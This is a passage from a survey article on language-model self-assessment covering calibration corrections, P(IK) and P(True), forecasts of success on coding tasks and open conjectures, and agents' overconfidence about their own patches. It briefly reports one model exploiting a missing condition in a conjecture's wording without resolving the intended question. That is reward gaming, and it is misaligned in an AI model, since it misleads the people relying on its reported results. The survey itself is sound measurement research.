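It is also possible to leave the model as it is and correct its figures afterwards. This takes a set of questions with known answers, on which researchers compare stated confidence with accuracy and fit a rule for converting one into the other. Tian and colleagues used temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number $\beta$. For an answer that is either right or wrong, it replaces the stated probability $p$ with

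$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a stated 90% becomes 75%. Fitting $\beta$ on a fifth of the data reduced GPT-3.5's single-guess error on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084. On TruthfulQA, the error fell only from 0.389 to 0.256, possibly because this formula never moves a stated confidence from above 50% to below it, however often the model is wrong. Giving each phrase its own fitted value is more flexible, and reduced the TruthfulQA error from 0.306 to 0.125 (see the earlier table).

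Neither correction made the confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the fitted phrases, Tian and colleagues' ranking measure for GPT-3.5 fell slightly on SciQ, from 0.703 to 0.674. Temperature scaling cannot change AUROC, because the formula is increasing for any positive $\beta$ and so keeps the answers in the same order. Fitting a separate value for each phrase can change the order of the phrases, which would help if a model were right more often after "likely" than after "almost certain", but two answers with the same phrase still get the same number.

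For example, Cacioli's trained model states only two confidence figures, 95% and 5%, and each is off by about 17 points. Replacing them with 77% and 22% would bring the calibration error on those questions close to zero, but the AUROC would remain 0.774. Abstaining below a threshold would not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. If the model withheld every answer it had marked 5%, about 114 of the 498 answers it gave would be wrong, and about 110 of those it withheld would be right. Its $S_{\text{aware}}$ would be about 77, matching the AUROC, as it always does when a signal has only two values and the threshold lies between them.

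A confidence threshold is useful when a model tends to give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. If Fable 5 had withheld every answer below 90 in Sánchez's test with only the relevant documents, its accuracy on the answers it gave would have risen from 89.4% to 94.8%, but it would have withheld 18 right answers along with 8 wrong ones. The same threshold would have withheld none of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.

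A fitted correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on arithmetic, where its median accuracy was 21%. On the questions with several right answers, its median accuracy was 65% and its stated confidence was too low. Similarly, a correction fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 on ConfidenceBench would change little and leave the model badly overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam.

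Stated confidence can even rank wrong answers above correct ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a small task of guessing an author's age from a written answer. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Confidence thresholds are usually used to send the least confident replies to a human checker. For these five models, that would have found wrong answers no better than choosing replies at random, and for three of them it would have done worse.

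## Asking before the model answers

Prior self-assessment is a forecast from the question alone. It can be a yes or no, a probability, or a choice between trying the question and passing it on. Confidence stated with an answer refers to that one answer, while a forecast has to cover every answer the model might give. Suppose the model answers question $x$ with $y$ in a share $P(y \mid x)$ of its attempts, and $c(x,y)$ is the chance that $y$ is right. The ideal forecast is then

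$$s(x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, c(x, y)$$

which is the share of attempts at $x$ that succeed. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state confidence both before and after reasoning, recommends different training targets for this reason. The earlier figure should match how often the model solves the question, and the later one whether this particular answer is right.

Even when a model forecasts its exact chance of solving each question, the forecasts can't fully separate the attempts that succeed from those that fail. In a hypothetical example, a model solves half of its questions 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, and forecasts exactly those figures. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC against single attempts is only 0.71, because some attempts at the easier questions fail and some at the harder ones succeed.

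Forecasts are attractive because they are cheap. A yes or no takes a few tokens, and a full solution to a hard problem can take thousands. A program could use the forecast to decide whether to let the model answer, run a web search, call a tool or send the question to a stronger model. If a right answer is worth $G$, a wrong one costs $L$ and passing costs nothing, trying pays whenever the forecast $p$ satisfies

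$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the cut-off for attempting a question is a 50% forecast chance of success. If it does nine times as much harm, the cut-off is 90%. This rule treats the forecast as a probability, so it needs good calibration. Choosing the best 20 questions to attempt requires only a good ranking.

### P(IK), a trained forecast

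The best-known early work is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic. The researchers forecast P(IK), the probability that "I know", by adding a value head, an extra output that produces a single number after the last token of the question. They trained it together with the whole model. People often cite P(IK) as evidence that a model can say what it knows when asked, but the forecast came from the value head, not from a written reply. The researchers also tried training the model to give a percentage in words, but dropped the idea after early experiments showed no major gains.

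For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data held 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The training loss for that question is

$$-20 \ln p - 10 \ln (1 - p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 2/3$, the model's success rate. The table shows results for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. A question counts as known here if more than half of the 30 answers were right, so the AUROC measures how well P(IK) sorts questions, without the luck of a single attempt.

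| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing word in a story (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

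The four training tasks were the first four in the table, so school maths was new to the model in both cases. Training on trivia alone taught the model something about every other task, but mostly how to rank questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly. On arithmetic it ranked questions very well, but its probabilities were far off. On LAMBADA it gave nearly every question a low probability.

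P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had included no such articles.

A forecast like this might reflect only how hard a question is in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of equal size and similar ability, pre-trained on different data. On 650 trivia questions that only model A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On 826 questions that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's forecasts therefore contained some information specific to that model, but the difference of about six points is small compared with the gap between easy and hard questions.

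These were base models from 2022, and the term "P(IK)" has since been used more loosely. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), for instance, uses it for a judgement obtained only by prompting. On the SelfAware questions, its scores for telling answerable from unanswerable ones ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 depending on the model. Those figures can't be compared with the ones in the table because both the method and the task are different.

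### Forecasts on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their chances of solving 1,140 short Python tasks. The models had no special training for making these forecasts. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem, warned that a later failure would be very costly, and asked for only a percentage. The model then attempted the task in a separate conversation.

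Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still ranked the tasks better than chance, giving higher forecasts to those they could do. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at forecasting than less capable ones. Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better as they became more capable, but most of them still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

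To test whether experience helps, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying \$1 for working code and charging \$1 for a failure. They ran 512 series, drawing equally from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract offered. The prompt kept the whole history, including whether the code had worked for each contract the model accepted.

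By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. The models whose profits rose did better mainly by turning down more work, since their ranking of the tasks improved only slightly. Their stated forecasts fell much less than their acceptance rates, and every model's average forecast stayed above 50% despite repeated failures.

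Even so, at each level of accumulated profit, a single cut-off on a model's stated forecast correctly predicted nearly all of its decisions. The cut-offs were well above 50%, the forecast at which a contract breaks even. A model whose forecasts are too high can therefore still make sensible choices if its cut-off is also too high.

### Reasoning that solves the problem first

For these two experiments, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero on models that can think before they reply. Otherwise, a model could write and check a short Python function in its hidden reasoning before estimating its chance of success. The estimate might be very accurate, but the model would be judging an answer it already had, which would save none of the computation needed to answer.

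In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning changes the model's judgement. They had Qwen2.5-7B write out solutions to maths problems, cut each solution off at various points, and asked "Can you solve this problem correctly?" after each piece. As the pieces got longer, the probability of "yes" moved towards 0 or 1. Because they measured how well this probability predicted the model's own final yes or no, the result shows that the judgement settles during reasoning, but not whether it becomes more accurate.

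Switching reasoning off also has a drawback, because most people now use models with reasoning on. A better solution is to choose tasks that the model can't finish by thinking alone, such as repairing software that it has to inspect and run. Barkan and colleagues did this in their third experiment, which used 499 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified and allowed up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventual success.

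They expected the estimates to improve as the model learned more about the task, but mostly they didn't. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and of the ten models only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The final estimate ranked tasks significantly better than the one after the first call for only four of the ten, all from OpenAI. The Sonnet models' rankings improved for a few steps because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. Their confidence then rose gradually on the other tasks too, and the rankings became worse than at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

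Agents, models that use tools to work through a task, still make overconfident forecasts in 2026. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models only the description of a computer-terminal task and asked each for the probability that it would complete the task. They averaged five forecasts and compared the average with the results of up to 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 is an open model with 744 billion parameters, and the other two have nine billion each. The last row is calculated from the success rates, as for ConfidenceBench above.

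| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easier tasks | 72.8% | 55.1% | 42.0% |
| Overconfidence, easier tasks | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Overconfidence, harder tasks | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |
| Brier score, easier tasks | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Score for a constant, honest forecast | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The large model is clearly the best calibrated, yet even its forecasts score slightly worse than a constant forecast would. Overconfidence explains only part of this. Mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so subtracting each model's average overconfidence from its forecasts would lower the Brier scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, still close to what a constant forecast achieves. Pulling the forecasts closer together as well might help a little more. On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2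 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise found that confidence stated early in long web-search tasks only weakly predicts failure. Even at the end of a task, when the model had all the information it would get, the calibration error was still 0.34. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents before, during and after their work. Some predicted 77% success but achieved 22%.

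### A hundred open conjectures

Mathematicians now use AI models on unsolved problems and would like to know which problems are worth the computing time. A model can't have seen solutions to these problems in training, because none are known. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that combines geometry with differential equations. The model was told to include only those it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. It stated a probability for each on 12 August 2026. The attempts ran until 1 September and used web search, computation and several copies of the model working in parallel.

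The researchers then removed 13 entries. Eight had already been solved when the model made its forecasts, six by other people and two by the model itself while it was preparing the list. Those two are a larger-scale case of the hidden reasoning problem. Three more entries were not clear true-or-false statements. In the last two, the researchers' wording left out a condition, and the model had exploited the omission without settling the mathematicians' original question.

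The model resolved nine of the remaining 87 conjectures, with proofs or counterexamples that the proof checker Lean verified. Its success rate was 0.103, while the mean forecast was 0.617, which would have meant about 54 solutions.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (4.8%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5.3%) |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (17.6%) |
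| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (37.5%) |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, and always saying 10.3% would have scored 0.09. The AUROC, however, was 0.714.

The difference between those two measures matters a great deal when choosing problems. Khaitan and colleagues split the list at a forecast of 0.75. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures at or above that level (23.5%) and 5 of the 70 below it (7.1%). A mathematician who could attempt only 17 would have got four results by following the forecasts, compared with fewer than two on average by picking at random, but would have missed the other five. The mathematician also couldn't have relied on the forecasts to judge whether an attempt was worth its cost. On the terms of Barkan and colleagues' contracts, all 87 conjectures would have looked worth accepting, but accepting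 them would have lost \$69. Accepting only the top 17 would still have lost \$9.

Nine successes is also a small sample. If the forecasts contained no information, four or more of the nine would rank in the top 17 by chance about 7% of the time. The successes weren't independent either, since one argument resolved two linked conjectures and another resolved three.

A more basic limit is that the model chose the problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so we don't know how it would have done on conjectures it rated at 10%. If it rightly gave low forecasts to hopeless problems, the study understates its ability to rank open problems in general. The same selection probably exaggerates the overconfidence. Even a forecaster with no general bias overestimates some problems by chance, and those are more likely to end up on a list of highly rated problems, so the results will probably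 fall short of the forecasts. This is unlikely to account for a gap of 51 points, though. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. On the conjecture it rated at 90%, it got as far as a set of inequalities it could not prove.

### Training the judgement

Because prompted models forecast their own success poorly, several groups have returned to training models to do it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose between solving a question and delegating it to a stronger model. They labelled each question by sampling five answers. They counted a maths question as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were, because guesses are more likely to be right on multiple-choice questions.

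Yang and colleagues compared fine-tuning on the labels with reinforcement learning, which gave the model +1 for a choice that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't. Fine-tuning on bare labels taught some models the right choices but made them much worse at solving the questions. On average, the six models kept 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. Because training also changes which questions a model can solve, its choices can match the old labels perfectly and still be wrong about what it can solve now. The researchers therefore sampled new answers after training and scored the choices against those.

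With reinforcement learning, the models kept all of their performance. For Qwen3-4B, the average of the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate" rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. The model wrote about 150 tokens before each maths decision, which is short for a solution but leaves some room to work out an answer. A format that puts the decision first did about as well when Yang and colleagues tested it, so the gain is unlikely to come from solving the problem before deciding.

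Part of the maths score comes from recognising the type of question. The test mixed school problems with competition problems, and a model could do well by delegating the competition ones. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the decisions among questions from the same source, the scores fell by only 3 to 10 points, so the models' skill beyond recognising the type is real but modest.

They also used 722 programming problems to repeat Kadavath and colleagues' check for model-specific knowledge. After controlling for how often an unrelated model solved each problem, the correlation between a Qwen model's decisions and its own success rate was still 0.22 to 0.32. With the roles reversed, the correlation was 0.04 to 0.09.

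Even a modest ability to predict whether it will answer correctly helps a model decide which questions to pass to a larger one. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of the maths questions correctly, and a much larger model answered 86%. When the trained Qwen3-4B chose which questions to pass on, accuracy was 80%, compared with 72% when the same number were passed on at random.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step and rewarded it according to the final outcome. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, AUROC rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Those figures overstate the model's ability, since a formula that used only the step number and the length of the reply reached 0.79 to 0.86. Hathidara then trained the agent on live household tasks in a text game and looked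 at the earliest steps, where the step number doesn't help predict the outcome. AUROC there rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control trained only on the format. The agent had learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed, as expected of a forecast made before anything has happened.

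### Facts learned later

A forecast, trained or untrained, is only useful if it stays accurate as the model changes. Developers regularly fine-tune models on new facts, which changes what the models know. Fu and colleagues tested how this affects a forecast made by asking "Can you answer this question correctly?" and taking the probability of "yes" relative to "no". In seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, fine-tuning always raised accuracy, but in six it lowered the forecast's AUROC. The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B, where accuracy rose by 12 points while the forecast's AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely better than chance.

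In a larger test, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the answers to 5,000 trivia questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 68% to 87%. It then judged almost every question answerable, including new ones, although its accuracy on new questions had fallen from 67% to 55%. Kadavath and colleagues had found that P(IK), a model's predicted probability that it knows the answer, rose when they put the relevant article into the prompt. Facts learned through further training apparently don't update the model's prediction in the same way.

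Retraining the judgement afterwards repairs most of the damage. In all seven models, a second round of fine-tuning, to predict which questions the updated model could answer, raised AUROC above its original level with little or no loss of accuracy. Fu and colleagues' full method trains the judgement on a series of snapshots taken while the model learns, so that the same question can be unanswerable in one snapshot and answerable in a later one. With a final stage of reinforcement learning, it reached an AUROC of 0.809 on new trivia questions. A rival method reached 0.810 when applied to the original model, which had not been taught new facts.

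The repair weakens over rounds of new facts unless the judgement is retrained. Over three rounds, the score of a judgement trained only after the first fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while one retrained after each round stayed near 0.80.

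## Asking after the model answers

In posterior self-assessment, the model sees a question together with an answer it has already given and judges whether that answer is right. The shortest way to ask for this is to follow up with "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. Researchers more often write a new prompt that shows the answer and asks for a verdict of true or false, a confidence phrase such as "very high", or a probability. Stated confidence also concerns one particular answer, but the model gives the answer and its confidence in the same reply. In posterior self-assessment the answer comes first, so before asking for a judgment, a researcher can place other answers beside it, change who seems to have written it, or replace it with a different one.

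Judging an answer can in principle be more accurate than forecasting, because a forecast can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same question. A judge who checked every answer could reach an AUROC of 1. The same measures apply, but $K_{\text{aware}}$ is now the share of right answers the model accepts, and $U_{\text{aware}}$ is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

### P(True)

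Kadavath and colleagues, who trained the forecast P(IK), also introduced the best-known way of asking a model about an answer it has already given. They sampled an answer from a model and presented it as a proposed answer in a new prompt, along with the question and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with one of the two letters. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

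The probability gives more information than the verdict. If a model assigns 55% to "(A)" for one answer and 95% for another, its most likely reply is "True" both times, but P(True) still ranks the second answer higher. However, reading P(True) requires access to token probabilities.

The largest model tested, a base model with 52 billion parameters, separated its right answers from its wrong ones quite well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. They were typically close to 50%, and in arithmetic almost every answer scored above 50%, including the wrong ones. Putting 20 solved examples from the same task into the prompt made the probabilities reasonably accurate. The examples improved AUROC much less, so they mainly taught the model what level of probability to use. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model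 size.

Showing the model several of its own answers also helped it judge whether one of them was correct. The researchers sampled five answers to a question, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and asked about one of them. For a question about who the third US president was, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. Judgements clearly improved on tasks with short answers, but less so on code and school maths, where the answers are long.

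One likely reason is that the list shows how often the model agrees with itself. A model that names Jefferson in most of its attempts is more likely to be right than one that names five different people. When Kadavath and colleagues did not draw 20 examples from the task, they used a fixed prompt that accidentally demonstrates this rule. In each of its six solved examples, the proposed answer is true if it appears three times in the list and false if it appears once. A model could have copied that pattern by counting, without checking any facts. Counting would still be useful, but it measures consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

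A model's own answers were also harder to sort into right and wrong than those of smaller models, which were easier to judge whatever the size of the model judging them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to the line between what it would accept and what it would reject. This is plausible, since a model rarely produces an answer it would rate as implausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because answers from larger models were even harder to judge. Kadavath and colleagues also point out that a base model usually can't tell which text it wrote itself. Chat models now can, because their input marks every message as coming from the user or from the assistant, the role the model plays.

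Post-training makes P(True) less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, showing each of the four options in turn as the proposed answer. The calibration error of P(True) was higher for the chat version in all six pairs, averaging 0.29 compared with 0.10 for the base models. In the worst case, Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 0.02 to 0.65. Since only one option in four is right, an error that large means the model gave a high probability to most of the wrong options too. The good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues reported is therefore a poor guide to how well calibrated a chat model will be.

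### Conflicting verdicts from early chat models

*Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the most cited comparison of asking models what they know before and after they answer. A later revision uses January 2024 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model and two small open models. All five are obsolete, but the experiment clearly shows how two prompts can give conflicting results.

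Each model received 500 questions from each of three datasets, under three prompts. The first told it to answer if it could and otherwise to reply "Unknown", which makes it an instruction to abstain more than a pure forecast. The second demanded a short answer. The third displayed that answer and asked whether it was correct, allowing the replies "True", "False" and "Unknown". These are the results on Natural Questions:

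| Model | Declined in advance | Answers matching the key | Own answers judged right | Verdicts agreeing with the key | Agreement if always "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.2% | 34.6% | 90.2% | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| ChatGPT | 57.4% | 33.4% | 84.4% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 29.2% | 27.2% | 72.8% | 45.0% | 72.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.6% | 16.6% | 58.4% | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 11.2% | 68.0% | 37.9% | 88.8% |

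GPT-4 had the most right answers but was almost the worst at judging them. It judged 451 of its 500 answers right, though only 173 matched the answer key. Even if those 451 included all 173, the other 278 were wrong, which is 85% of GPT-4's 327 wrong answers. A user who kept only the answers GPT-4 judged right would have raised accuracy from 34.6% to 38.4% at most.

ChatGPT's self-assessments contradicted each other more clearly. It responded that it did not know the answer to 57.4% of the questions, but rated 84.4% of the answers it then gave as correct. These shares add up to 141.8%, so they overlap on at least 41.8% of the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the overlap was at least 45.2%.

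The models tended to decline questions they were more likely to get wrong. When made to answer, ChatGPT correctly answered 26.5% of the questions it had declined and 42.7% of those it had accepted. For GPT-4 the figures were 9.2% and 39.2%. Counting a refusal as an admission of not knowing gives both models $S_{\text{aware}}$ scores of about 59, so they were about equally good at recognising what they didn't know. The main difference was that ChatGPT declined almost four times as often. GPT-4's verdicts after answering could not have scored above 57.5, so they were no better than its refusals.

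The 38.87% agreement with the key can't cover all 500 answers, because any share of 500 is a multiple of 0.2%. Ren and colleagues probably left out the verdicts of "Unknown", so the comparison with always saying "wrong" is approximate. Exact matching is also strict, so it marked some correct answers wrong. But even if true accuracy was 20 points higher, the largest gap that *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* found on this dataset, GPT-4 still approved at least 78% of its wrong answers.

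On easier questions, the agreement rate overstates how well a model judges its own answers. GPT-4's verdicts on its TriviaQA answers agreed with the answer key 76.6% of the time, but 75.8% of those answers were right, so a verdict of "right" every time would have agreed nearly as often.

| Model | TriviaQA: verdicts agreeing | TriviaQA: best constant verdict | HotpotQA: verdicts agreeing | HotpotQA: best constant verdict |
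|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.6% | 75.8% | 45.7% | 71.4% |
| ChatGPT | 72.0% | 69.0% | 43.1% | 79.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 69.8% | 65.2% | 44.0% | 81.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.6% | 51.2% | 54.9% | 88.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 63.8% | 27.4% | 89.2% |

Ren and colleagues also gave the models ten Wikipedia passages with each question. Relevant passages usually improved both the answers and the self-assessments, but irrelevant ones changed the self-assessments too. With ten random passages, GPT-4 matched the answer key on 34.4% of Natural Questions, almost the same as without passages. But it declined 71.4% of the questions, up from 15.2%, and judged 54% of its answers right, down from 90.2%. The random passages therefore mostly changed its response bias rather than its accuracy.

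### Newer models before and after answering

Comparing a model's confidence before and after answering is fairer if it gives the same kind of reply both times. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 state a probability from 0 to 100 before attempting a problem. The model then answered it with written reasoning. In a third prompt, the model saw the problem again with "your answer" below it and stated the probability that this answer was correct. The problems were 750 trivia questions, 500 maths questions from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles.

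| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

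Asking for the judgement after the answer usually helped, but only in mathematics did both calibration and discrimination improve by more than a point or two for both models. Sonnet's forecasts in mathematics were no better than chance, while its judgements after answering were fairly good. On trivia, calibration barely changed, and the small rises in AUROC are within the margin of error. A written solution contains steps that the model can check, whereas a trivia answer may be only a name, so seeing it adds little to what the model could already recall from the question.

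GPT-5.4's calibration improved most on logic puzzles, but its AUROC there rose by only 0.011. It became less overconfident but barely better at distinguishing the puzzles it had solved from those it hadn't. Even after the improvement, its Brier score was 0.313, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% confidence every time.

Sonnet got worse at judging its logic answers on both measures. Kale's explanation is that a long chain of reasoning can make the model more confident whether or not its answer is right, because the solution reads well. This is plausible, but Kale also limited every output to 450 tokens, which is short for a hard puzzle or proof. Some solutions may have been cut off, lowering accuracy for a reason the model could not have forecast. A model that later noticed the missing ending would seem to have gained insight from answering, so the limit may have inflated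 some of the improvements.

Two annotators sorted 200 wrong responses into three groups by type of error. Average confidence was highest for responses with fabricated facts or misused theorems, both before answering (84%) and afterwards (76%). The size of the drop did not reliably distinguish one type of error from another, so a user who relied on a sharp fall in confidence to spot fabrications would miss many of them.

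Kale also tested the two models in Marathi, a language spoken mainly in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Translating the original questions changed the calibration errors by at most 0.05. Three native speakers then wrote 201 new questions based on local news, such as which city a regional politician was visiting in 2023.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
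| GPT-5.4 | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

Both models did much worse on the local questions than on translated trivia. Trying to answer reduced their calibration errors by about a third, a far larger gain than on ordinary trivia, but their rankings remained close to chance. Their confidence seems to have dropped across the whole set without becoming much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The local questions also differed from the translated ones in other ways, including human grading with partial credit, so Kale doesn't attribute the whole decline to local knowledge.

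*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, another paper by Kale, tests five open models and the same two closed ones on nine datasets. Judgements made after answering were better than forecasts made before in nearly all cases, but usually only modestly. The biggest improvement was again in mathematics, where the average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for the closed models and from 0.59 to 0.62 for the open ones. A later judgement cost 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as a forecast because the model had to answer first. If the user wants the answer anyway, the only addition is one more short request. For the open models, classifiers that read their internal activity did better than the models' stated confidence, both before and after answering.

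### What a displayed answer reveals and conceals

A model can assess itself better after answering because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A model that can't solve an equation may still be able to check a proposed solution by substituting it. Attempting an answer can also reveal difficulties that weren't apparent from the question, such as a missing fact or contradictory steps.

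A model can rarely check a recalled fact this way. If it answers wrongly because it associates a musician with the wrong band, the same association will lead it to judge the answer correct. This would explain why Kale found so little benefit on trivia, and it implies that a model will rate its wrong answers about as likely to be correct as its right ones.

Kim and Kang (2026) found almost exactly that in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They tested five open models with up to nine billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. In one experiment, they inserted an answer where the model's own guess would normally go and had the model write only the probability. They did not identify the answer's author in the prompt.

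The models could barely tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. On average, they gave the correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer got more confidence in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. With ties counted as half, the models ranked the correct answer higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could reject answers that did not fit the question at all. When Kim and Kang inserted the answer to a different question, average confidence was 18%.

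On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. The prompt didn't say who had written the answer, so the model probably preferred its own for the content, which it had already found most plausible when answering. Wording made a larger difference. On TriviaQA, the dataset's standard form of a correct answer got 11.4 points more than the first alternative on its list of accepted forms. The standard form was usually closer to how the models would have written the answer.

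A longer answer can look competent even when it is wrong. Models usually judge their answers better after giving them, but the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested on 100 software tasks were an exception. They ranked their chances of success slightly better when they saw only the task and the original code than when they reviewed a finished patch, a set of changes meant to solve the problem. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these differences is statistically significant alone, but all three are in the same direction.

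In one task about a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name of an internal option. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a patch that looked sensible, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible solution anchors the agent reviewing it, which then gives less weight to how hard the task was.

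They tried to counter this by telling the reviewer to look for bugs before stating a probability of success. In another failed task, an ordinary reviewer saw a small, tidy change and stated 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the new data, and stated 25%. Across all tasks, this instruction reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5.

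The GPT model improved only because it lowered its confidence by about the same amount on all patches, 11 points on those that worked and 12 on those that failed. Fitting a correction to its original estimates would have reduced its calibration error much further, to 0.01, without any search for bugs. Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini 3 Pro by 5 and 18. This suggests that searching for bugs helped these two models tell working patches from failed ones, though the sample is again too small to be sure. The search also cost more than twice as much, at 52 cents per patch compared with 23.

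### Preference for the model's own answer

Chat models also express more confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. To isolate this effect, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer in two ways. In one, the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, and the user then asked how confident the model was in "your answer". In the other, the user's message included both the question and the answer, and asked how confident the model was in "the answer". On MMLU, they did this with all four options, so most of the answers attributed to the model were not ones it had chosen.

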